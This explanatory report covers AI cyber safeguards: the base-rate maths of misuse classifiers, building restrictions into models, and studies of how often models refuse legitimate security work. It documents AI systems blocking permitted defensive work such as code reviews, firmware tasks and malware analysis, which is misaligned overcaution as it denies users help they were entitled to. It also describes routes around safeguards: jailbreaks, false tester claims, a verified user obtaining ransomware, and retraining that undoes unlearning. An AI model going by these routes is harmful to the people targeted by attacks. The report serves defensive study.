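| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 19,998 |
| Harmless blocks for each malicious one | 101 | About 200 |

At the first setting, about 99% of the blocked requests are harmless, although the classifier classifies about 99% of all requests correctly. The stricter setting catches about one more attack and wrongly blocks another 9,999 requests.

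The stricter setting is worthwhile if one missed attack does more harm than roughly 11,000 wrong blocks. That is probably not the case for a request to deface a small website, but it may well be for an exploit that could spread by itself through hospitals. This is the reasoning behind a wider margin for a stronger model. A wrong block also does less harm if the system falls back to another model that still gives the user a decent answer.

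Real detection rates can be well below 99%. In OpenAI's evaluation, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity activity, compared with 94.8% in biology. OpenAI filled the evaluation with difficult and borderline cases, so the system may do better on ordinary traffic. In the illustrative example, a system with an 80.6% detection rate would miss about 19 of the 100 malicious requests.

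OpenAI is less worried about single misses because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the monitor had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each harmful step, an attacker would get through three in a row less than 1% of the time. The chances are not independent, though, because a wording that gets past the monitor once will probably work again. This is why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

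Adding a second classifier can reduce wrong blocks without moving the first one's cutoff. Suppose the first classifier in the example sends suspicious requests to a slower one instead of blocking them. If, to use invented figures again, the slower classifier confirms 95% of the malicious requests it receives and clears 90% of the harmless ones, the system blocks 94 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests. That is five fewer attacks and about 9,000 fewer harmless requests than the first classifier would block alone.

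### How verified identity changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the request is malicious ÷ chance of seeing it if the request is harmless)

In the example, the odds that a random request is malicious are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The classifier flags 99% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 99, making them 1 to 101. The flag is strong evidence, but malicious requests are so rare that a flagged request is still probably harmless.

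Verification is evidence in the other direction. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of the harmless requests come from verified users but only one in 100 malicious requests does. Verification then multiplies the odds by 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or one-fiftieth. If it has no effect on how often the classifier is right, the million requests divide as follows:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Malicious and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Odds that a flagged request is malicious |
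|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified users | 1 | 499,950 | About 1 | About 5,000 | 1 to 5,050 |
| Everyone else | 99 | 499,950 | About 98 | About 5,000 | 1 to 51 |

If the developer lets flagged requests from verified users through, it avoids about 5,000 wrong blocks and misses about one more attack. In the earlier example, the stricter classifier setting caught about one more attack but wrongly blocked about 10,000 more requests. A request from an unverified user is then more likely to be an attack, because nearly all the attackers are in that group. A developer could therefore justify stricter rules for unverified users, including honest ones who have not applied for verification or cannot.

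The benefit depends on keeping attackers out of the verified group. If 20 of the 100 malicious requests came from verified accounts, perhaps stolen ones, relaxing the safeguards for those accounts would let about 20 attacks through. A cyber-permissive model may also write better exploits for a thief than any public model would. These risks are the argument for the security keys and login rules that both companies now impose.

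Stricter vetting helps only if it turns away attackers at a higher rate than honest users. Suppose a new requirement cuts the share of malicious requests that come from verified users from 1% to 0.1%, and the share of harmless ones from 50% to 5%. Verification still divides the odds that a request is malicious by 50, so approved users are no more trustworthy than before, but there are far fewer of them. Requiring money or a company structure could easily have this effect. Requiring a record of responsibly reported flaws should do better, because an attacker has less reason to build one.

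The same rule applies to an account's history. Anthropic is starting to use "account trust signals" in its safeguards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which could let some users through without a formal application. Repeated flags make an account more suspect. If two flags on the same account were independent, they would raise the odds in the example from 1-to-9,999 to almost even. But a penetration tester repeatedly triggers flags for the same innocent reason, so the second flag adds much less evidence than the first. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". Suggesting that a flagged user apply for trusted access is one way for it to find out whether the user has a legitimate purpose.

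## Can the restriction be built into the model itself?

Researchers have built small language models in which a developer can switch off certain knowledge or lock it behind a secret key, without training a separate model for each group of users. The two main methods, both from the summer of 2026, work well on the tasks their inventors chose, but those did not include writing exploits, which may be much harder to separate from a coding model's other abilities.

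### Why developers want this

Classifiers run alongside the model on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one can run it without them. Refusal training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers, so its effects remain in any copy. But the model still has the skill it was trained to withhold, and anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

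Models that stay on the developer's servers have a milder form of the same problem. A jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, kept nearly all of its security skill when OpenAI turned off the outer blocking. A model that was unable to write a working exploit could not be jailbroken into producing one.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, regard Wybitul's option of separate models with different knowledge as the ideal. The developer would train one model for each class of user, excluding from its training data whatever those users should not have. But each model would need its own pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text and code. Five classes of user would require five training runs and five models to keep on servers, which is far too expensive for a frontier model.

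### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering is the part of this ideal with the most evidence. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it to keep knowledge related to biological threats out of open-weight models. Its filter first checked each pretraining document against a list of suspect terms. About 92% of the documents contained no more than two of the terms and needed no further check. Slower machine-learning classifiers examined the rest.

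In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words and pieces of words) from the training data instead of whole documents. Using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, they found that this reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. The effect was stronger in larger models. Their largest filtered models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to match unfiltered models in medicine.

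Developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Exploit code would be harder to filter out because the boundary between it and other code is less clear, whereas virus genomes are fairly easy to recognize and remove.

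Unlearning takes less compute because it starts with a finished model and trains it to do badly on a chosen subject. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tried this with multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The model became much worse at questions about attacks while keeping nearly all of its general computing knowledge. That is encouraging, but answering multiple-choice questions about attacks is very different from writing attack code. Unlearning also tends to be easy to undo. Roland and colleagues found that brief retraining reversed most of the effect of another method, MaxEnt.

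### Separate modules for sensitive subjects

Roland and colleagues developed a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which is meant to provide the benefits of several filtered models while training only one. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic, which also helped supply the computing power.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a much smaller block, or module, for each sensitive subject. The developer labels the training data by subject. In the main experiment, training then worked as follows:

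1. When the model reads ordinary text, the core runs and learns from it. One time in five, a randomly chosen module runs too, so that the core works well with or without modules.
2. When the model reads text on a sensitive subject, such as virology, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only half the time.
3. Modules for other subjects neither run nor learn.
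4. After training, the developer turns on the modules that a particular user may have and turns off the others.

For an input *x*, the output of the block is therefore

core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts new text on that subject as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. A perfect method would score at least 1 on every subject the user is allowed to access and 0 on all others.

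The researchers first tried GRAM on a tiny model of 26 million parameters trained on two million children's stories, treating four of the 48 story topics as restricted. One test story begins with a boy who wakes to a strange whirring noise outside. The model had him find a small, glowing alien in the yard when the module for aliens was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The table compares GRAM with filtering, unlearning and branching. In branching, the developer trains one model on ordinary data and then trains a copy of it, or a small add-on called an adapter, on each restricted subject. Laboratories do something similar when they train a cyber-permissive model, but their public model already has much of the skill.

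| Method | Ordinary topics | Restricted topics kept | Restricted topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching with adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Branching with full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

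GRAM came very close to filtering on every measure, and both held up better than unlearning, which retraining almost completely undid. But even filtering left the removed topics at 0.78, so the model was weaker on them but still had substantial ability. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models' performance on any one subject depends mostly on general knowledge of language, which they also learn from the rest of their training data.

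Developers also face a tradeoff between sharper separation and a better shared model. When the core never learned from restricted stories, scores were 0.69 on the removed topics and 0.90 on ordinary topics. When the core always learned from them, the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.97.

### The test on dual-use subjects

The more realistic experiment used models of 800 million parameters. The core learned from 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and research papers. Four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a now uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module had about 40 million tokens of its own, so the sensitive material made up only 1% of the total.

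GRAM again roughly matched the filtered models in what it kept and what it removed. It used as much training computation as one ordinary model, while filtering used five times as much. Branching with adapters did about equally well until the researchers turned on several adapters at once, which made the model worse. GRAM's modules worked in combination, so four of them could give 16 sets of permissions.

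To test whether the knowledge was gone, Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, around 1.3% of the data used to train that subject's module. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but the retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt's unlearning. The test represents an attacker with limited resources, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

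GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. In a test with a 400-million-parameter model, the researchers labeled only half of the training data. Filtering treated all the unlabeled text as ordinary and left the removed subjects at 0.85, while GRAM brought them down to 0.60, though it needed different module sizes to do so. GRAM probably did better because once a module begins to specialize in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabeled text on that subject. This would help with code, because nobody could label every security-related file in a large collection by hand.

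Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared versions that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. As the models grew, those trained with filtering or GRAM fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, and retraining recovered less. Performance on the permitted subjects stayed close to normal. The trend is promising, though the researchers ran each method only once at each of the two largest sizes.

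### One set of weights and a secret key

A developer could use GRAM for an open-weight model by deleting the sensitive modules before publishing the rest. A vetted user who wanted the missing abilities would then need extra files from the developer. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "tiered language model", which the developer publishes in full but only approved users can fully use.

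The key to such a model is a list of neurons and attention heads (the units that relate words in a text to one another) to swap between layers. In the 180-million-parameter model, the key swaps 878 pairs of neurons and two pairs of attention heads, about 5% of all parameters. The swaps change where the parameters sit but not their values. The model works as an ordinary public model until someone applies the key, which gives it additional abilities.

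A developer cannot add this lock to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues rearranged 5% of the parameters in Qwen-3-8B, an existing open-weight model, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore train the model in both arrangements from the start, in two stages:

1. In pretraining, both arrangements learn from the same public text. The movable parameters learn only when the key is in use, so the public arrangement comes to rely on the other 95%.
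2. In private training, the developer freezes that 95% and trains the movable parameters on restricted data with the key in use.

Because both arrangements share the movable parameters, the second stage could also change the public model. To prevent this, training minimizes the sum of two quantities:

error on the restricted data with the key + 0.1 × change in the public model's predictions on public text

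Running the keyed arrangement at only one step in 20 adds about 5% to the compute needed for pretraining. In a separate comparison, the public model needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary one.

El Feghali and colleagues demonstrated the lock with three abilities that stand in for dangerous ones. They trained the keyed arrangement of a 650-million-parameter model on Spanish, and it improved steadily while the public arrangement did not improve. They then taught a model of the same size to follow instructions. On a standard test in which another AI model judges the answers, its win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% with the key and fell to about 15% without it. They also trained the 180-million-parameter model to memorize 400 invented biographies, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. It recalled every fact with the key and none without it.

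They used the biographies to test for leaks:

- **Retraining.** An attacker who has half of the biographies retrains the public model on them. It learned that half perfectly but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Models that had never seen any biographies gave the same result.
- **Part of the key.** Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the correct swaps.
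- **Traces in the weights.** Private training made some of the movable parameters unusually small. A simple detector that already knew how many there were could partly identify them, with a score of about 0.54 out of 1, but it could not tell which ones to swap.

These results are much better than those for earlier models that unlocked an ability when a password appeared in the prompt. A few demonstrations were enough to recover those models' locked abilities.

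However, the biographies make the retraining test easy for the lock to pass. Knowing one invented person's salary reveals nothing about anyone else's, so an attacker cannot work out the missing half. But someone who studies enough examples of a skill can handle new ones. The public model could presumably learn to follow instructions from the same published dataset that El Feghali and colleagues used for the keyed one, and an attacker might teach it to write exploits from public collections without ever finding the key. The lock protects information that the attacker does not have, but a developer would also want it to protect skills.

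### What happens if the key leaks?

Anyone who obtained the key could unlock every published copy of the model. The developer could publish a new model with a new key, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, and the old key would still unlock them. The developer also could not monitor what people did with the unlocked model on their own computers.

The key would also be easy to pass on. In its most compact form, it would take up less than 6 kilobytes for the smaller model and an estimated 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. El Feghali and colleagues count this as an advantage because developers can easily distribute the key to approved users, but a thief could also distribute it easily.

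A developer can have several keys, but each opens a tier, not an individual account. In one experiment, El Feghali and colleagues put German, Turkish and Spanish behind three keys, with each tier including the languages below it. Everyone in a tier would share the same key, so a leaked copy would not show who had leaked it. A separate key for every customer would need its own group of parameters and its own training. A stolen API key, by comparison, works only until the customer replaces it or the developer closes the account.

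El Feghali and colleagues leave key management to future work. Until someone solves that problem, a tiered model seems better suited to protecting private company data, where a leak would mainly hurt the owner, than to restricting exploit writing, where a leak would hurt other people.

GRAM has no key. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer decides which modules to turn on for each user and can change that decision later. If the developer deletes a module before publishing the weights, nobody can unlock it because it isn't in the published file. A stolen module would do the same damage as a leaked key, though, and a thief who took the complete model from the developer's servers would have every module.

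### Can exploit writing be separated from programming?

GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. The core was trained on the experiment's ordinary code, about 2.4 billion tokens covering every language except Lisp. Turning the module off therefore made the model worse at predicting academic papers, but didn't remove what the core had learned from code about C, memory and debugging, which an exploit writer needs. Lisp was easier to separate because it looks different from other languages, whereas people write exploits in the same languages as other software.

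A developer who wanted to go further would have to decide which code belongs in an exploit module. When maintainers repair a memory error, they often save the corrected code with a description of the mistake and an input that used to crash the program. A model can learn from this record how to avoid, repair and trigger the error. Putting such records in the restricted module would deprive the public model of examples of secure coding, while leaving them in the core would teach it much of what an attacker would want to know. GRAM copes well with missing labels, but here a correct label would place the same record in both the module and the core. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap this much.

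Anthropic's models provide some evidence about how large the overlap is. The company intentionally avoided training Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cybersecurity tasks, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026). Opus 5 improved greatly at them anyway as it became more capable in general. The table shows results that Anthropic obtained with the safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
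|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model triggered a memory error | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets on which it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Full exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multistage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5, which suggests that a model good enough to review code will also be good at finding what is wrong with it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute similarly considers attack skills in general a byproduct of progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. In the institute's tests, an early version of Opus 5 took over a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 did.

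Opus 5 was behind at writing exploits, as it was in a later comparison with Mythos 5.1, so that skill may be easier to separate from a model's other abilities than finding flaws is. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from avoiding cybersecurity training, because the Opus and Mythos models differ in other ways. Mythos Preview had also become good at writing exploits without training aimed at that skill, and Opus 5 wrote about six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8.

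While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic also experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, according to *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* (2026). The model was less capable in this area than Mythos Preview, but it was less capable overall too, so the comparison does not show whether the experiment worked.

GRAM could still work. Leaving out cybersecurity tasks is weaker than keeping exploits and security papers away from the core, because Opus 5 could still have read about exploits in pretraining. A module might hold specialist techniques that appear in few other places, such as methods for escaping a particular sandbox.

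But the favorable trend in GRAM's results may be less reassuring than it looks, because the compute ratio compares a restricted model with an unrestricted model of the same size. A larger restricted model could fall further behind its unrestricted counterpart and still write better exploits than any smaller model. A working exploit threatens a vulnerable server even if an unrestricted model would have written a better one. A capable model might also make up for missing knowledge by reasoning from general principles or reading a public explanation that the attacker pastes into the conversation.

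### Which sizes and tasks remain untested?

The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, and the largest tiered model had 650 million, small enough to pretrain in three and a half days on eight Nvidia H100 processors. El Feghali and colleagues used harmless stand-ins for sensitive abilities because they could not evaluate the real ones in models this small. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text. Neither team asked a model to write an exploit or repair a flaw, so their results cannot show whether a developer could remove a model's ability to write exploits and keep its ability to repair flaws.

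They also do not show what happens in post-training, when a developer teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. The risk of weakening it seems especially high for a coding model. If the model practices finding and fixing difficult bugs after pretraining, its core could learn some of the skills that the developer tried to confine to a module. To prevent this, the developer would have to sort the practice tasks as carefully as the pretraining text.

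The security of the tiered model's lock is also uncertain. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof that an attacker needs the key, and they expect that stronger attacks could exploit the traces that private training leaves in the weights. GRAM would be complicated to build into a frontier training run, and Roland and colleagues think developers may prefer not to use it for that reason. A laboratory would also have to choose the modules before pretraining, without knowing which abilities the finished model will have.

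## How much legitimate work is blocked by mistake?

Researchers usually measure mistaken blocks by sending models security requests that they consider safe and counting the refusals. Some refusals are errors under the developer's own rules, while others correctly follow rules that the researchers think are too strict. A more accurate classifier would remove only the errors.

Figures from ordinary use are scarce. Anthropic reports fallback in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but The Hacker News noted that this only sets an upper limit on disruption across all users. If security work made up a tenth of all sessions and accounted for every fallback, the classifiers could have interrupted nearly half of the security sessions.

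### A test at three levels of risk

The most detailed test is CyberDualEval, which Saebo and colleagues published in November 2026. Its 430 tasks use software with known flaws. Vulhub, a collection of vulnerable web applications and services, supplied 207 of them, and Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, supplied 135. Another 74 are memory errors from a benchmark called CyberGym, and 14 are challenges from hacking competitions. Each task consists of three separate requests, for a total of 1,290:

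1. For analysis, the model receives the source code and has to find and explain a flaw, with no hint about what is wrong.
2. For the proof of concept, it also receives a description of the flaw and has to demonstrate it in the simplest way that works.
3. For the exploit, it receives the same material and has to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running commands or retrieving private data.

Saebo and colleagues count all the analysis requests as safe and all the exploit requests as risky. They divide the proofs of concept using their experts' four-level scale. They count as safe the 157 at levels 1 and 2, which would leave an attacker with a lot of work to do, and count the other 273 as risky. The totals are 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

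Each of ten models received every request once. A request counted as refused if the model declined it, a filter stopped it, or the system fell back to a weaker model.

For 401 of the requests, the work could also be checked automatically for correctness. This validated subset has 190 analyses, 125 proofs of concept and 86 exploits. An analysis counted as correct if it matched a hidden answer or another confirmed flaw in the same files. A proof of concept or exploit had to work on the vulnerable version of the software and fail on the patched one.

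| Model | Analysis refused | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused | Exploits refused | Validated risky requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1% | All | All | All | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | All | All | All | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | All | All | All | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Between 1% and 49% | All | All | All | None |
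| Claude Opus 4.8 | At most 27% | 93.0% | 75.8% | At least 83% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | None in a 50-task sample | 3.8% | 12.8% | 62% in a 50-task sample | 41.4% |
| Three open-weight models | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | 59.3% to 63.6% |

(Most of the analysis percentages, and the limits for Opus 4.8, follow from totals that Saebo and colleagues published.)

The commercial models refused requests for exploits far more often than requests for analysis, which is less risky, but their refusal rates hardly rose with risk among proofs of concept. Five of the seven refused every proof of concept, including those that only crash a program without giving an attacker control over it. GPT-5.6 Terra had the largest increase of any model, refusing higher-risk proofs of concept nine percentage points more often than lower-risk ones. Opus 4.8 refused the lower-risk ones more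 often than the higher-risk ones.

Astra's results are close to those of a simple rule that answers every request for analysis and refuses everything else. A model that followed this rule perfectly would answer 73.3% of the safe requests, and Astra answered 72.4%. Its classifiers therefore made very few errors under that rule. The rule itself blocked defenders, because it puts a harmless crash test in the same group as a working attack.

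Opus 5.5, by contrast, refused about 209 of the 430 analysis requests. The work that Anthropic warns may trigger a block on this model includes searching compiled programs for flaws but not searching source code, so most of these refusals look like errors by Anthropic's own standard.

The blocks were also very unevenly spread. In the 190 validated analysis requests, the researchers named the files to search and asked for a structured report. Opus 5.5 solved 147 of these, and its success rate of 78.1% on the safe requests it answered implies that it answered nearly all 190. That leaves only about 33 answers among the other 240 requests, which did not take this narrow form. The form of the request seems to have mattered more than the type of software. Three-quarters of those 240 requests involved Vulhub's web applications, but Opus 5.5 answered nearly all of the Vulhub requests in the validated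 group. A maintainer may rarely be blocked when asking Opus 5.5 to check one file, but is blocked most of the time when asking it to find whatever is wrong with the whole program.

The three open-weight models completed between 61.9% and 68.2% of the validated safe requests. Opus 5.5 completed nearly as large a share as the weakest of them, even though it refused every request for a proof of concept and so completed only requests for analysis.

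Safeguards around the commercial models caused nearly all of their refusals. Of 5,614 refusals, 5,586 were filter stops or fallbacks, and the model itself declined in only 28. The filters often acted first, so the models might still have declined many of these requests without them. For example, 863 of Astra's 865 refusals were immediate.

On older models, the block often came late. Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal and GPT-5.6 Terra used about 367,000, while GPT-6.1 Sol used only 262. An honest user pays for the work done before a late block and loses time on it. A late block is also poor protection, because in 12 cases the two older models had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in the workspace.

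CyberDualEval does not estimate how often a typical security team gets blocked. Its tasks nearly all involve finding and demonstrating flaws, whereas defenders also read logs, configure firewalls and install patches. It ran each request once, which is enough to show the large differences between models but not to measure small ones. The boundary between safe and risky proofs of concept is uncertain because the experts who rated them often disagreed about the exact level.

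In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of problem to rules that ban broad topics or classify requests only by their offensive uses. They propose that developers instead judge the technical content of a request, regardless of the user's stated purpose, on five points: how much it contributes to an attack, how much risk that creates, how complex the work is, how much it helps defense, and how often legitimate users need it. A crash test for a repaired bug would then be much more likely to be allowed than a tool for taking over a server.

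### Does it help to explain the purpose?

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary defensive work. Its 2,390 prompts come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Meta had already measured false refusals in 2024 with its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, but it used synthetic challenges, whereas these students needed help during a simulated attack.

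The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. Refusals were most common for system hardening (closing off ways into a computer), at 43.8%. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis.

All three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models refuse. Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they included vague answers and advice to consult a professional. Counting only flat refusals would give lower rates.

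Their findings on wording may have lasted better. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. But such words are a poor guide to which prompts are refused. When Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals from these words and from claims of authorization, they scored 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning raised the score to 0.827. The models seem to have learned to avoid requests that resemble attacks, and much defensive work resembles them.

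The models refused 21.8% of students' prompts that included a claim of authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of prompts without one. The rate was 50.0% for prompts that also contained a suspicious word, but that figure probably rests on few cases, since the published rates imply that only about one prompt in 20 contained such a word.

When the researchers rephrased refused prompts to remove the claim, the rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of this drop may be luck, because a model that refuses once may agree the next time. GPT-5.4, for example, refused exploitation tasks in two or three of five runs, according to *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026). (That work promotes its developers' own security model as the alternative, so they had an interest in reporting GPT-5.4's refusals.)

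Saebo and colleagues tried something similar with five newer models on 50 tasks. They put one of four explanations before each request: a university assignment, defensive work on the company's own software, an authorized test for a client, or a benchmark. The explanations had little effect on three models. Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, between 37.0% and 50.7% with an explanation compared with 53.4% without one, and still refused every risky request. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, between 20.8% and 50.6% with an explanation compared with 54.5% without one.

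Opus 5.5 gives honest testers less help when they describe their job, and GPT-5.6 Terra gives attackers more help when they falsely claim to be testers, so neither change is useful to a developer. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) discusses separate research on web vulnerabilities in which agents could also be led to treat a request as legitimate testing. It cautions that such results do not prove that a filter that ignores the user's role must make a particular error at a particular rate. The results do support checking a tester's role outside the conversation, as the trusted-access programs do.

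### Which work triggers the classifiers?

Questions about security seem to be blocked by mistake less often than work on code. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the pseudonymous tester seconds0 put 120 multiple-choice questions from academic subjects to Fable 5. The classifiers blocked 43, all in biology, chemistry or medicine, including all 15 from high-school biology. They blocked none of the 15 on computer security. With a sample that small, the true rate for security questions could be as high as about 18%, but it was clearly far below the rate for biology.

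Agents that work on real programs are blocked more often. *MobileCybench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find flaws in mobile apps and prove them by building exploits. The two agents that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, were blocked 86 times in 66 runs. A run counted as a failure if a block stopped the agent from building its exploit, so the agents' results reflect Anthropic's policy as well as their own skill. Many of these blocks were probably intentional, since Anthropic restricts exploit development.

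In Anthropic's own tests on security-related coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5.1, released in September, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

### What users have reported

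Complaints grew in April 2026. That month, PiunikaWeb (2026) described researchers who could not get help with vulnerability work, and a developer who found that Claude Code returned an error when asked to analyze its own source code. Later that month, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with new safeguards. SC Media, summarizing The Register's coverage, counted more than 30 GitHub reports in April of Claude Code blocking apparently harmless work, including standard software development and cybersecurity teaching materials.

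In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security researcher Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share changes to their code. Claude Code blocked the request, replying that it appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, and linked to an application for the Cyber Verification Program. Helton applied, and Anthropic approved the application a few days later.

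The approval covered dual-use work but explicitly excluded ransomware. Helton then asked for ransomware, and Claude Code wrote it, although the safeguards had earlier blocked a question about settings. This was an early version of the program, but it shows that a system can block legitimate requests and still allow prohibited ones.

Several complaints came from people who were not doing security research. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects GitHub reports from developers of firmware, the software built into devices. One had been loading firmware onto circuit boards and setting eFuses, tiny switches in a chip that can be set only once and often hold security settings. Others had been auditing their own servers or making their own software harder to attack. This work follows ordinary documentation from chip makers and system vendors,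 but it involves many terms, such as "secure boot", that also appear in discussions of attacks.

According to yurukusa, one block could end a whole session. The classifier rereads the conversation with every message, so once the conversation contained enough security material, even "continue" triggered another block. In one case, the trigger was a blocklist of 17,000 lines that a tool had displayed. The developer then had to start over and pay for Claude to read the project again. (yurukusa sells a newsletter about Claude Code's failures and so benefits from interest in them.)

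The explanation about accumulated material is plausible for Claude but does not hold for every system. When Saebo and colleagues kept GPT-5.6 Terra in the same conversation from analysis through to the exploit, refusals on 50 tasks fell from 44 to 41.

Malware analysis has also been blocked. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described asking Claude Code to explain an installation script from the Shai-Hulud worm. The script searched the folders of AI coding tools, including Claude Code's, for login tokens. Claude Code refused, although Anthropic later listed such analysis as benign on Fable 5. However, the newsletter reconstructed the request from memory, and the request included a question about which servers received the stolen data, so an outsider cannot tell exactly what triggered the block.

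Fable 5 drew similar criticism after its release in June. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who had worked on the Wassenaar talks, told The Atlantic about a test in which IT experts gave Fable deliberately insecure code and it refused the prompt "review the code for security issues" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Such reviews are a basic part of writing secure software. Anthropic has since allowed everyone to use the model to search source code for security issues, so refusing this request would now be a clear error.

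Refusals do the most harm during an attack. Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, calls the lost help a "safety penalty" and reports that switching to an open-weight model during the July break-in delayed Hugging Face's response. Hosting such models is Hugging Face's business, so a hospital or water utility would probably take much longer to switch, if it could switch at all. Talos advises organizations to measure how often models refuse their requests before an emergency occurs.

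These accounts establish that the safeguards have blocked legitimate work and show where to look for errors, but not how common the errors are. People rarely report requests that go through, and the number of reports depends on how many people use the product and whether they think complaining will help. Some reports also leave out the exact request, so readers have to trust that it was harmless.

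In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply that appears to come from the company behind the code editor Cursor said that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than its predecessor. The reply said the company was also seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code" from other users, but it gave no rate.

### How the laboratories defend the blocks

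Anthropic does not dispute that it blocks harmless work, and some of the blocks are deliberate because of the safety margin. Anthropic wrote that the classifier it retrained in June blocks the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards in over 99% of cases. It accepted more false alarms to achieve this, even though it considered the technique a borderline case.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to be strict, since the US government had restricted the model over that report. But mistaken blocks waste the time of the model's users, including volunteers who maintain software that others depend on. Anthropic's explanations of the tradeoff include diagrams of the safety margin but no false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot judge whether the burden on users is reasonable.

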